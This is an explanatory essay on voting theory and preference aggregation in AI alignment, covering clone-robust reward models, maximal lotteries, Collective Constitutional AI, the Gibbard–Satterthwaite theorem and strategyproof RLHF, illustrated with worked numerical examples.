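Human populations take decades to change, but software can be copied in seconds. If AI systems are only tools, this creates no new problem, since an organiser can treat any account run by an AI as fake. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider future systems that could claim political equality because they are conscious or matter morally in their own right for some other reason. If one such mind and its copies could double in number every day, and there was enough hardware,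 they would outnumber humanity in 33 days and be entitled to govern by ordinary democratic principles.

Unlike a fake account, each copy of a participant might have interests of its own and a legitimate claim to a vote, so an identity check would correctly accept them all. A supermajority requirement would not help for long either, because the copies could soon pass any threshold short of unanimity.

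Bostrom and Shulman tentatively conclude in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either modify the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. Baum points out that identical minds would share weaknesses, so a single cyberattack might change the values of a huge number of voters. He suggests that if artificial minds are vulnerable enough, this may be a reason to give them no vote.

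### Ways to fix who counts

Counting only those who were alive on a fixed date would discourage both killing and copying. The organiser would record their values and go on counting them after they died, so killing them later would gain nothing. But an attacker who knew the date in advance would have a reason to kill or copy before it. The organiser would have to choose a date in the past, and any recent date would leave the effects of earlier violence in place. The system would also become less representative every year. Eighteen years after the date, no child would count, and the recorded values might not cover problems that had arisen since. Bostrom and Shulman think past generations should perhaps count as part of humanity, but they are discussing shares of future resources. Setting resources aside for the dead is easier than working out how they would vote on a new question.

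Fixed weights for groups would make a group's influence independent of its size. If humans had half of the total weight and digital minds the other half, making more copies would not give digital minds any more power over humans. Within the digital half, though, one company's copies could still outvote all other digital minds. Killing nine tenths of a group would not reduce its influence either, because each survivor would count ten times as much. But an attacker could spare people who agreed with them or bribe the few survivors, and a group with no survivors would have nobody to vote for it. Someone also has to decide which groups exist and who belongs to each, and that person could manipulate the result in the same way as someone who draws electoral districts.

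Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who copies themselves might have to share their existing vote with the copies. If a mind made 999 copies, each of the 1,000 minds would have a thousandth of a vote. This removes the political incentive to copy, but the copies may live different lives and disagree, and each would have almost no say because of how it came into existence. That is hard to reconcile with a principle they also propose, that beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status regardless of their origin. They reply that equal moral status doesn't always require equal treatment, and that humans would probably accept similar limits if they could duplicate themselves.

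It is also unclear what counts as a copy. A company could give each mind slightly different memories and tastes, or train new minds that shared a political loyalty without being copies. A rule that gave less weight to minds because they resembled each other would also penalise humans who happened to agree.

The alternative is to keep one vote per mind and limit how many minds people may create. Shulman and Bostrom mention quotas, or a bond that creators would have to post to cover the needs of new minds. They suggest that societies would probably also restrict human reproduction if people could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes. Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would need to be able to monitor privately owned computers to govern what happens to digital minds. The limits would also have to apply everywhere, since a country that ignored them could create a majority in any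 worldwide vote. A commenter in the online discussion *ideas wanted democracy in an em world*, about elections among emulated human minds, doubts that such limits would last. Copies would be valuable to anyone rich enough to run them, so the commenter considers a large majority of copies without a vote one likely outcome.

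## What happens when someone changes the options being compared?

Copying a participant adds votes. Copying an option adds none, but it can still change which option wins.

The simplest form of the problem is vote splitting, in which similar options divide their supporters. In 1934 Joe Dunne narrowly beat Peter Zimmerman for the Republican nomination for governor of Oregon, and Zimmerman then ran as an independent. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* reports that Zimmerman got 95,519 votes and Dunne 86,923, so the Democrat, Charles Martin, won with 116,677. An option that loses but changes which of the others wins is called a spoiler.

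In 1987 the economist Nicolaus Tideman formally defined similar options. He called a group of options a set of clones if no participant ranks an outside option between two of its members. Tideman recalled winning a school election by nominating his opponent's best friend.

Agenda setting means deciding which options people compare and in what order. In the earlier example with 23 participants, whoever arranged the rounds could choose the winner. Someone who can only add an option has less power, but often enough to change the winner.

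### Copying a losing answer

Clones, or near-identical options, reduce each other's chances of winning under plurality, but under other rules they can help each other or a third option. The Borda count, which RLHF approximates, is especially easy to exploit by adding clones.

In the earlier example with twenty participants, A beats B and C by 12 to 8 each, and B beats C by 15 to 5. The average win rates are 60% for A, 57.5% for B and 32.5% for C. Now someone adds a copy of C. It ties with C, and it does exactly as well as C against A and B. A's win rate is still 60%, but B's becomes

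$$\frac{8 + 15 + 15}{60} \approx 63.3\%$$

and B takes the lead, although A still beats every other answer head to head. B gains because it beats C by more than A does, and the copy makes that advantage count twice. Nobody has copied B, so a developer who checks only for copies of the winning answer would find nothing.

If C and its copy each get half the usual weight, the averages return to 60% for A and 57.5% for B.

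The same thing can happen without an attacker. Halpern and colleagues point out that a language model's answers to a prompt tend to cluster around a few ideas, repeated with different wording, order or length. The number of versions of an idea in the dataset depends on how the developer sampled and filtered the answers as well as on what people like.

Majority rules don't automatically solve the problem. In the example with 23 participants, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, Copeland voting ends in a three-way tie. If someone adds a copy of C that ties with C, B beats both versions of C and wins alone with 2 points. Each version of C gets 1.5 points and A gets 1.

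### A reward model that discounts near copies

A developer can find exact copies and merge them before training. Near copies are harder to handle, because any cut-off for merging leaves some pairs just outside it. Procaccia and colleagues therefore ask for a guarantee that covers near copies. They represent each answer as a point in space, with similar answers close together, and assume that every participant values nearby answers almost equally.

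Let r be the scores learned from a set of answers M, and r′ the scores learned after someone adds an answer x′. The method is *robust to approximate clones* if, for every set M and every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that whenever x′ lies within ε of some x in M,

$$|r'(x) - r'(x')| \le \delta \quad\text{and}\quad |r'(y) - r(y)| \le \delta \;\text{ for every } y \in M$$

The first condition gives the two near copies almost the same score. The second keeps every older score almost unchanged. Both assume enough data for the observed win rates to match the true ones.

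The standard fit fails this test even with a perfect copy. The proof uses a population of three types with these rewards:

| Share of participants | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | ln 100 | ln 10 | ln 1 |
| 30% | ln 10 | ln 1 | ln 100 |
| 30% | ln 1 | ln 100 | ln 10 |

In the Bradley-Terry-Luce formula, each step of ln 10 makes a participant ten times as likely to choose the better option as the worse one. Option a starts with an average win rate of about 54.5%, compared with 50% for b. After someone copies c, a falls to about 51.3% and b rises to 54.6%. The copy is at distance zero from the original, so this change happens however small ε is.

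The proposed repair gives each answer a weight w equal to the share of the whole space that lies nearer to it than to any other answer in the dataset. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of the two answers' weights, and the penalty on large scores also uses the weights. Procaccia and colleagues illustrate this with a square that has one answer at each of the corners (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If someone adds a near copy of the third answer at (0.9, 1), the original's weight drops to 0.025 and the copy gets about 0.395. Their combined weight is 0.42, slightly more than the original had alone, and the weights of the other two answers fall slightly to 0.34 and 0.24.

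Procaccia and colleagues proved that this weighted fit is robust to approximate clones. It ranks options by their weighted average win rate, while the ordinary fit uses the unweighted average. If the answers are spread evenly over the space, the two fits are identical.

### Describing Paris

Procaccia and colleagues also tested both methods on text. They used OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini to write short descriptions of Paris and to simulate three types of annotator.

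| Share of annotators | Really like | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | romance | art | food |
| 30% | food | romance | art |
| 30% | art | food | romance |

For each comparison, they drew two topics at random and had the model write a new description of each. They also drew an annotator type and asked the model to choose as that annotator would. One dataset of 1,000 comparisons used the topics food, art and romance. A second dataset of the same size added "restaurants", a near copy of food. They trained small neural networks on each dataset with both the standard and the weighted method, and averaged the scores over 20 training runs.

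With the standard method, romance had the highest average score in the first dataset and art had the highest in the second. This matches the win rates we would expect if annotators always followed their stated tastes. In the first dataset, romance would win 55% of its comparisons with other topics and art would win 50%. Art beats food 70 to 30 and romance loses to it 40 to 60, so adding restaurants would raise art to about 57% and lower romance to 50%. With the weighted method, the scores barely changed between the two datasets.

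The experiment shows that the effect can occur in neural networks as well as in formulas, but not how often. Procaccia and colleagues chose the topics and tastes to produce a conflict, and they note that ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" might not fall into such separate categories. The annotators were simulated, and each description appeared in only one comparison, whereas the theorem assumes plenty of data on every pair.

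### Who decides what counts as similar?

The weights depend on how the developer turns text into points, measures distance, and defines the space of possible answers. Halpern and colleagues conclude that the method replaces the task of finding duplicates with that of specifying when two answers are close. In the Paris experiment, the points came from an OpenAI embedding model, which converts text into a list of numbers, and the space was a cube in many dimensions. Romance also stayed on top with a second space, closer to the observed answers.

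That choice won't always be harmless. Let w<sub>C</sub> be the share of total weight held by C and any copies of it in the twenty-participant example. Counting each option as tied with itself, as the theorem does, the difference between the weighted win rates of A and B is

$$0.1 - 0.25\,w_C$$

A leads if C and its copies have less than 40% of the weight, and B leads if they have more. When the three answers are weighted equally, C has 33%, so A leads. But an answer alone in a large empty region could easily have more than 40% without any copies, so a developer who prefers B could make it lead by choosing a distance measure that puts C in such a region. This choice would be hard to spot, because every embedding gives some answers more room than others.

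An outsider who knows the measure can exploit it too. They would want a version of C that people judge exactly as they judge C but that the embedding places far from it, perhaps because it is in verse or begins with a long anecdote. They could generate thousands of versions and submit the most distant one. The developer could defend against this by measuring similarity from how participants judge the answers rather than from their text, but that takes many comparisons of each answer, and bribed participants could distort those as well.

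An embedding can also err in the other direction by putting opposing answers close together, such as "the law should allow this" and "the law should not allow this," which differ by one word. The proof excludes such cases by assuming that people value nearby answers almost equally. Where that assumption fails, the method treats two opposing positions as copies and gives each too little weight.

### Protecting the group and choosing its member

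In voting theory, a rule is *independent of clones* if adding or removing a clone never changes whether its group wins or whether any option outside the group wins. A stricter standard, *composition consistency*, requires the rule to give the same result as a two-stage vote that applies it first with each group of clones treated as a single option, and then within the winning group.

*From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* illustrates the difference with twelve participants and two clones, a₁ and a₂.

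| Participants | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 3 | a₁, a₂, b, c |
| 2 | a₂, a₁, b, c |
| 4 | b, c, a₂, a₁ |
| 3 | c, a₂, a₁, b |

Under plurality, b wins with four first places, although a₁ would win with five if a₂ dropped out. Instant runoff avoids this. It eliminates a₂ first and transfers its two votes to a₁. It then eliminates c, and a₁ beats b by 8 to 4. But nine of the twelve participants prefer a₂ to a₁, so although the right group wins, the winner is the member that most participants rank lower.

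This matters when the options are drafts of a principle. Suppose a₁ and a₂ are two wordings of the same rule for a chatbot, and a₁ contains a loophole. Under instant runoff, an organiser who wants the loophole can get it by putting both drafts on the ballot. If participants choose between the drafts first, a₂ wins. Under a composition-consistent rule, a preliminary vote between clones doesn't change the result, so the organiser can't use it to pick the draft.

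| Rule | Independent of clones | Composition-consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, Borda | no | no |
| Instant runoff | yes | no |
| Beatpath, Split Cycle | yes | no |
| Ranked Pairs, accepting every way of breaking ties | no | no |
| Ranked Pairs, one fixed participant breaks ties | yes | yes |
| Uncovered set (one version) | yes | yes |

Ranked Pairs goes through head-to-head majorities from largest to smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle. Beatpath and Split Cycle deal with cycles in other ways. The uncovered set excludes an option if some rival beats it and everything that beats that rival also beats the option.

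Both composition-consistent rules have drawbacks. Ranked Pairs with a fixed tie-breaker gives one participant more power than the others, so someone who expects a tie would know whom to bribe. The uncovered set yields a single winner only if there is a Condorcet winner.

*From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* gives an algorithm that makes any rule composition-consistent if the rule treats all options alike. The algorithm arranges the clone groups in a tree, with smaller groups inside larger ones. It applies the rule to the groups at the top, then to those inside the winning group, and so on until it reaches a single option. If the original rule treats participants equally and elects a Condorcet winner, the modified rule does too. It is also fast to compute if the original is.

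However, reward learning needs a score for every answer, so a full ranking matters more than a single winner. The same paper proves that no rule that produces rankings can both be composition-consistent and treat all participants equally. This obstacle comes from ties and may disappear with an odd number of participants.

The standards also affect whether people will offer options. A candidate who fears splitting the vote may withdraw, and a developer may hold back a second version of a model. If candidates prefer a winner from their own group, independence of clones means that running cannot leave any of them worse off. With a composition-consistent rule, the organiser can make this easy to see by asking a candidate whether to stay in only after the candidate's group has won. The organiser promises that if the candidate stays in, the winner will come from that group. The candidate can check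 this promise against the result without trusting the organiser or understanding the rule.

### Near copies and narrow majorities

Both standards apply only to perfect clones. The protection is lost if even one participant ranks another option between two near copies, and with thousands of participants somebody probably will. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) proves that no rule that follows the majority when there are two options can be fully independent of near clones, however similar they are.

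A voting rule that follows the majority between two options can't always keep the same result when a near copy of an option is removed. Suppose a hundred people vote on A, C and C′, a near copy of C. Forty-nine rank both C and C′ above A, forty-nine rank A above both, and two rank the options C′, A, C. Without C′, A beats C by 51 to 49. Without C, C′ beats A by 51 to 49. If removing a near copy never changed the result, A would have to win the full vote because of the first comparison, and C or C′ would have to win it because of the second.

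The weighted reward model avoids this contradiction because it guarantees only that scores will change little. If two answers have almost equal scores, a small change can still reverse their order. Halpern and colleagues note that when a developer trains a model to optimise strongly for the reward, a small gap in scores can shift a large share of the model's answers. A clone attack, like bribery, is therefore most promising where opinion is closely divided.

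### Choosing by lottery

When the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, any single winner loses to something. A *maximal lottery* instead assigns each option a probability. Let M(y, y′) be the share of participants who prefer y to y′ minus the share who prefer y′ to y. A lottery p is maximal if, against every other lottery q,

$$\sum_{y,\,y'} p(y)\,M(y,y')\,q(y') \ge 0$$

If someone draws one option from p and one from any other lottery, on average at least as many participants prefer the option from p as prefer the other one. A Condorcet winner is chosen with probability 1. In the twenty-participant example, the lottery always picks A, whether or not the copy of C is included.

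In the cycle among the 23 participants, A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 7. With three options in a cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so A gets 3/11, B 7/11 and C 1/11. Adding an exact copy of C would split C's 1/11 between the two copies and leave the probabilities of A and B unchanged.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) showed that a training method called Nash learning from human feedback aims at this lottery. The method treats training as a game between two language models, won by the one whose answer people would prefer, and looks for a strategy that no opponent can beat. It never gives answers a score. In practice, the model plays against versions of itself.

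They compared an algorithm of this kind with RLHF by fine-tuning a small open model, Gemma 2 2B, to name a favourite colour. They sampled 2,048 comparisons from a simulated population in which two people ranked the colours red, green, blue and three ranked them blue, red, green. When the only options were red and blue, both methods trained the model to answer blue, the majority's choice. When green was added, the RLHF model switched almost entirely to red, while the model trained with the lottery method still answered blue. Everyone ranks green directly below red, so green is a clone of red under Tideman's definition, and adding it helps red under RLHF because red wins every comparison with it. In a third test, with cyclic preferences, the model trained with the lottery method gave each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF model settled on one arbitrary colour.

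The test was easy for the lottery method because there were three possible one-word answers and the algorithm could look up the share of people who preferred each colour, whereas RLHF had to learn a reward model. With real answers, developers have to estimate preferences between texts that nobody has compared, and an attacker can try to distort the estimate.

Maximal lotteries also have a better worst-case guarantee for average welfare, which comparisons can't reveal exactly. Let η measure how consistently participants choose the answer that benefits them more. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that, for large η, the best achievable average can be at least about η times what RLHF delivers, but is at most about η/2 times what a maximal lottery delivers. No rule that sees one anonymous comparison per participant can guarantee a ratio much smaller than η/2.

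An attacker can completely change a maximal lottery by adding a near copy of an option. In the vote with a hundred participants, A has probability 1 before C′ is added. If the other ninety-eight are evenly split between C′ and C, then C′ beats both rivals and gets probability 1. Small bribes can also have large effects. In the 23-participant cycle, bribing one participant to move B above A makes B the Condorcet winner and raises its probability from 64% to 100%.

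A lottery also gives different users different answers to the same question. This may be fine for a question about colours, but it is hard to defend for medical advice, where one user in eleven might get an answer that the majority ranks below another. When there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always chooses it, so an option preferred by a 49% minority has no chance. Choosing one participant at random treats minorities better, and it also handles exact copies of an option, because the copies share the original's probability.

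*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) adapts the idea to ranking AI models when the preference data are uncertain. Its lottery allows for a range of possible preferences, and adding variants that are equal to or worse than an existing model doesn't change the other models' probabilities. Flooding a leaderboard with weak variants would therefore bring no benefit, but the guarantee doesn't cover a variant that does slightly better than the original against some rivals.

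### When participants write the options

In the cases so far, someone other than the participants has written the options. Public consultations often let participants propose options too, which reduces the organiser's power over the agenda but lets anyone add clones.

In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI experiment, about 1,000 US adults voted on short statements and could add their own. They used Polis, an online platform where people agree with, disagree with or pass on each statement. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 each. Statements with broad support became the model's principles.

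Participants on Polis judge each statement separately, so a second wording doesn't take votes from the first. Copies matter at the next stage, constitutional training, where a model compares answers according to a principle drawn from the list. An idea that appears in ten wordings would come up ten times as often as one that appears once. The researchers therefore removed duplicates and merged similar statements, doing by hand what the similarity weights do.

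Each step between the first statement and the final list is a form of electoral control in the technical sense, whatever the organisers' motives.

The researchers started the discussion with some example statements of their own, which added options and showed participants what kind of statement the organisers expected. During the vote, they removed statements they considered unsuitable, such as irrelevant or hateful ones. Few people would object to most of these deletions, but deciding what is irrelevant requires judgement. An organiser who considered animal welfare irrelevant to chatbots could keep it out of the constitution without changing any votes.

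Participants cast about 34 votes each, so most saw only a small part of the list. The order in which the platform shows statements therefore affects which ones get enough votes to be considered, and a statement submitted on the last day has less chance than one submitted on the first.

Merging statements changes what people voted for. Suppose 90% agree that a chatbot should be honest and 60% agree that it should correct users who are wrong. If the organiser merges them into "be honest and correct mistakes", nobody has voted on the result, and the second statement enters the constitution because the first is popular. If the two were kept separate, the second could be dropped under a 70% threshold. Rewording has a similar effect. It is needed because participants wrote opinions about how AI should behave, while training needs instructions for choosing between answers. Someone must also decide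 what happens when two accepted principles conflict, and Halpern and colleagues point out that this leaves further discretion after the vote.

In more recent exercises, companies have mostly controlled the options themselves. OpenAI supplied both the prompts and the answers in its 2025 survey on the Model Spec, so outsiders couldn't flood the survey with copies, but participants also couldn't raise a subject that OpenAI had left out. Anthropic's dialogues with religious and cross-cultural groups involved no vote, so there was no list of options to protect.

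An organiser who wants participants to write the options can let outsiders check how those options are handled. The organiser would publish every submitted statement, including the deleted ones, with the reason for each deletion and a record of which statements were merged together. Outsiders could then repeat the count with different merges. If a principle is still selected under every reasonable grouping, it matters little who grouped the statements.

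## Can an aggregation rule make honest answers the best strategy?

Participants can distort a result without outside help by reporting preferences they don't hold. A rule is strategyproof if no participant can gain by doing this, whatever the others report. A developer using such a rule could treat each report as honest, and participants wouldn't have to guess how others will answer.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

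In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that almost no voting rule is strategyproof, meaning that honest answers are always each participant's best strategy. Their theorem covers rules that turn participants' rankings into a single winner without using chance, when at least three options can win and participants may rank the options in any order. Under these conditions, the only strategyproof rules are dictatorships, in which one particular participant always gets the option they like best among those that can win.

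Dropping any of the three assumptions makes room for other strategyproof rules.

| Assumption | A strategyproof rule that is possible without it |
|---|---|
| At least three options can win | Majority vote between two options |
| Participants may rank the options in any order | The median, if the options lie on a scale and everyone prefers results closer to their own ideal |
| The rule doesn't use chance | Drawing one participant at random |

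The theorem guarantees that somebody can sometimes gain by lying, but not that this happens often. In the earlier example with twenty participants, nobody could gain by lying under the Borda count.

The proof is easiest to follow with two participants, Ann and Ben. Once Ann has reported, Ben's menu is the set of options he can still bring about by changing his own report. The rule must always give him his favourite from this menu, or he will sometimes have a reason to lie. It also follows that an option they both rank first must win.

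Suppose that when Ann ranks x first, Ben's menu contains x and y but not z. If Ben ranks z first and y second, y wins. But if Ann's full ranking is x, z, y, she would do better to pretend z is her favourite, because z would then be first on both ballots and win. A strategyproof rule therefore can't give Ben a menu like this. His menu must contain either one option or every option that can win, and further steps show that Ann's report doesn't affect which of these two kinds he gets. Ann is the dictator if his menu has one option, and Ben is if it has all of them.

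Gibbard extended the theorem in 1977 to rules that use chance. Someone facing a lottery cares how much better one option is than another, so Gibbard required honesty to give the best expected result however strong a participant's preferences are. He proved that every such rule is a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either depends on only one participant's ranking or can produce only two options. If there are at least three options, and one that everyone ranks first must always win, the rule must draw one participant at random, not necessarily with equal chances, and choose their favourite.

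*Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025) shows that restricting the possible strengths of preferences allows more strategyproof rules. Suppose there are three options, and everyone values their second choice at exactly the average of their first and third. A rule that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise picks one of the three options with equal chances, is then strategyproof. By ranking honestly, participants already give their favourite as much support as they can and their least favourite as little as they can. At best, a lie can replace their second choice with the equal lottery, or vice versa, and they value the two equally. But if some participants may be almost indifferent between their top two options, no strategyproof rule can be much more decisive than a random draw unless it sometimes picks an option that everyone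 ranks below another.

Allowing several winners doesn't make many more strategyproof rules possible either. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) examines rules that use a lottery and may choose a set of options rather than just one. For one class of preferences, the strategyproof rules that respect unanimity still amount to drawing one participant. For another, in which participants treat all options in a set as equally likely, such rules amount to drawing a pair of participants and returning both favourites, at least when there are four or more options.

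### A median on a scale

Suppose five participants are deciding how strict a chatbot should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and their ideal settings are 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9. The mean is 5. If the participant at 6 reports 10 instead, the mean rises to 5.8, which is closer to what they want. The participant at 2 could respond by reporting 0, and the result would soon depend on who exaggerates most.

The median is also 5, but the participant at 6 can't improve it by lying. Any report of 5 or more leaves it at 5, and a lower report moves it down, away from 6. The same reasoning applies to everyone else. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out because it assumes participants may hold any ranking, whereas here nobody would rank both 2 and 9 above 5.

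Now suppose an outsider pays the participant at 3 to report 10. The reports become 2, 5, 6, 9 and 10, and the median rises to 6. If the outsider also pays the participant at 2 to report 10, it rises to 9. Honest incentives therefore do not stop bribery. Strategyproofness ensures only that the participant at 3 wouldn't tell this lie for free, since it moves the result from two points away from their ideal to three. An outsider who gains more from a stricter chatbot than that participant loses can afford the bribe. (Schummer's finding that a median can be bribe-proof concerns deals between two participants. The participant at 6 would gain one point from the bribe, which is exactly what the participant at 3 would lose.)

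### Labelers with linear rewards

A chatbot's behaviour has many dimensions, and labelers usually compare answers rather than state the setting they prefer. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) asked whether a median could still make honest answers the best strategy under these conditions.

1. Every answer a has d known features, such as accuracy or length, with values φ<sub>1</sub>(a) to φ<sub>d</sub>(a).
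2. Each of k labelers attaches a weight to every feature. Labeler i's reward from an answer is the weighted sum

$$r_i(a) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \theta_{ij}\,\phi_j(a)$$

3. Each labeler judges n pairs of answers. An honest labeler chooses with the Bradley-Terry-Luce probabilities for their true weights θ<sub>i</sub>. A dishonest one picks false weights and answers every comparison as if those were their own.
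4. The developer trains a model on the data. Labelers care about their true average reward from the finished model's answers, and welfare is the average over all labelers.

One labeler can do great damage if the developer fits a reward function to each labeler and trains the model to maximize the sum. Suppose ten labelers care only about accuracy, with a weight of 1. An eleventh cares only about mentions of a certain brand, also with a weight of 1. Nobody cares about bullet points. The maximum weight allowed is 10. The model can give one of two answers.

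| | Accuracy | Brand mentions | Bullet points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer B | 0 | 0.1 | 10 |

With honest labels, A has a total of 90 and B has 0.1. If the eleventh labeler exaggerated their love of the brand, B would rise only to 1, because B hardly mentions it. But if they choose as if bullet points had a weight of 10, B's total becomes 100 and B wins. The liar gains 0.1, and each of the other ten loses 9. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a construction like this to prove that one strategic labeler can destroy almost all the welfare such a method could have produced.

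Training for the worst-off labeler rewards a different kind of lie. In another of their examples, labeler 1 gives the first of two features a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0, while labeler 2 gives each a weight of ½. Answer a has ½ of each feature, and answer b has ¾ of the first and none of the second. Answer a gives both labelers ½, while b gives labeler 1 ¾ and labeler 2 ⅜, so a is better for the worst-off. If labeler 1 pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, a appears to give them 0. The method then chooses b, and labeler 1 gets ¾ instead of ½.

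### What strategyproofness costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that any strategyproof method for k labelers can, in the worst case, achieve only 1/k of the best possible welfare, even with unlimited data. Their proof turns reward learning into an ordinary election by giving each answer its own feature, so that labelers can rank the answers in any order. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof method that doesn't use randomness must either always follow one labeler's ranking or choose between only two answers.

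A method that follows a dictator and one that lets only two answers win can both give bad results. Suppose one of 100 labelers is the dictator and values answer a at 1 and answer b at 0.99, while the other 99 value b at 1 and a at almost nothing. The method picks a, for a total value of about 1, when b would have given almost 100. If only two answers can ever win, everyone may consider both nearly worthless and value a third answer highly.

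For methods that use chance, the proof uses an example in which each labeler has a different favourite answer but all k labelers share a second choice that they like almost as much. Picking one labeler at random and returning their favourite pleases only that labeler, while the shared second choice would have pleased all k. The proof assumes that a rule that depends on one labeler always returns that labeler's favourite, but Gibbard's theorem also allows a coin toss between the labeler's top two answers, which would select the shared answer half the time. To cover that rule as well, the example needs to give each labeler at least two private favourites above the shared answer.

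If rewards are never negative, drawing one of k labelers with equal probability and choosing that labeler's favourite achieves, on average, at least 1/k of the best possible total reward. Each labeler has a 1/k chance of being drawn, so the expected total is at least 1/k of the sum of what labelers would get from their own favourites, and the best possible total can't exceed that sum. The bound is tight, but it describes a worst case, and most real groups of labelers probably disagree less extremely.

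### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

To do better than 1/k, Kleine Buening and colleagues make an extra assumption about what the model can do and propose the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. A maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) is the set of weights that makes a labeler's choices most probable.

1. The developer fits separate weights to each labeler's comparisons.
2. Around each estimate, the developer marks out a region that very probably contains the weights the labeler acted on. The region shrinks as the labeler judges more pairs.
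3. The developer considers every way of picking one set of weights from each region, and takes the median of each feature's weights across labelers. This yields a range of possible medians.
4. The developer trains the model that scores best under the least favourable of these medians. This is the pessimistic part.

The extra assumption is that the model's reachable average feature values form a box, meaning the model can set each feature anywhere in its range without affecting the others. The best model for a given set of weights then maximises every feature with a positive weight and minimises every feature with a negative one. Only the signs matter, so with exact data the method amounts to a separate majority vote on the direction of each feature. If a labeler wants more warmth but the median weight on warmth is negative, reporting a larger positive weight doesn't change the median. The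 method avoids the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem because each vote has only two possible results.

Labelers can't report their weights directly, and estimation errors leave a small incentive to lie. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the guarantees are

$$\text{gain from lying} \lesssim \kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}, \qquad \text{lost welfare} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + \kappa^{*} k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

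Here κ<sub>i</sub> measures how poorly labeler i's comparisons cover the features of any model that training could produce, and κ* measures how poorly the comparisons of the labeler with the worst coverage cover the features of the best model. The first guarantee needs the broader coverage because a lie could steer training towards almost any model. The remaining incentive to lie is mostly harmless. A labeler may exaggerate to prevent an estimation error from flipping the sign of a weight, but has no reason to reverse the sign. The welfare guarantee still holds if labelers exaggerate in this way.

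The factor k means that the welfare guarantee requires a lot of data. With 100 labelers and 10 features, k√(d/n) falls to 0.1 only when each labeler has judged ten million pairs. This formula gives an upper limit, so the method may do better in practice, but participants in OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec judged at most 20 prompts.

The guarantee also holds only if the median weight is close to the mean. The proof derives this from the assumption that labelers' weights come from a distribution in which extreme values are very rare, but that assumption doesn't ensure it. In the college admissions example, the mean benefit of mentioning the Pell Grant is +3.2 but the median is −1, and adding labelers doesn't bring them closer. The median method would leave the grant out, just as ordinary RLHF does.

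### Can a model change one feature at a time?

The box assumption is plausible for a few independent settings, such as formality and the use of bullet points. If it had held in the brand example, the lie would have done no damage. The lie worked because no available answer was both accurate and full of bullet points.

But many features that people care about conflict. A longer answer is less concise, and a chatbot that refuses more risky requests helps with fewer of them. With 15 features, the model would need to be able to reach all 32,768 combinations of extremes.

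A small example shows how a conflict brings back the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose an answer has room for either detail or warnings, and three labelers attach these weights to them:

| | Detail | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Labeler 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Labeler 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Median | 2 | 3 |

The model fills the space with warnings, which have the higher median weight, and labeler 1 gets a welfare of 1. If labeler 1 reports a weight of 4 for detail, the median weight for detail rises to 4 and the model switches to detail. Labeler 1's welfare then rises to 2, labeler 2's falls from 3 to 0, and total welfare falls from 7 to 6.

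*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) works out the shape of the reachable set for a simple case. The model chooses between two given answers to each question, and people's preferences are again weighted sums of features. The reachable set is then a sum of line segments, one for each question, each running in the direction in which that question's two answers differ. It is a box only if the two answers to every question differ in a single feature. Real pairs of answers rarely differ in just one feature, so I would not rely on the box assumption for a general-purpose chatbot.

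Voting on each question separately works for a reachable set of any shape. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that this is strategyproof under any method in which an extra vote for an answer never hurts that answer, such as majority rule. A participant's total benefit is the sum of their benefits from each question, so a false vote on one question can't help them on another. The developer would not have to ask every participant every question, because it could work out their votes from their fitted weights. But the result holds only if each question has two answers. With three or more, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies again if participants may rank them in any order. Whoever narrows the choice to two also has a lot of influence.

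### Paying for honest reports

Another approach is to charge participants for their influence. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) imagine several groups, such as a company's departments or a city's hospitals, sharing the cost of training one model. Each group reports its size and a reward model. The provider trains the model to maximize total benefit, minus a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

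Without payments, lying usually pays. A group that sees some value in every answer, but more in some than in others, can always gain by pretending to like its least favourite answer even less. Sun and colleagues remove this incentive with a version of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment, a standard tool of auction theory. Group i pays for what its participation costs the others:

$$p_i = W_{-i}(\text{model trained without } i) - W_{-i}(\text{model trained with } i)$$

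where W<sub>−i</sub> is the total benefit to all other groups, minus the training penalty.

Ignoring the penalty, suppose group 1 would gain 7 from model A, while groups 2 and 3 would gain 3 and 2 from model B. A wins by 7 to 5, and group 1 pays 5, the total the other groups lose by not getting B. If A were worth only 4 to group 1, the group could still win by claiming 7, but it would pay 5 and end up 1 worse off than if it had answered honestly.

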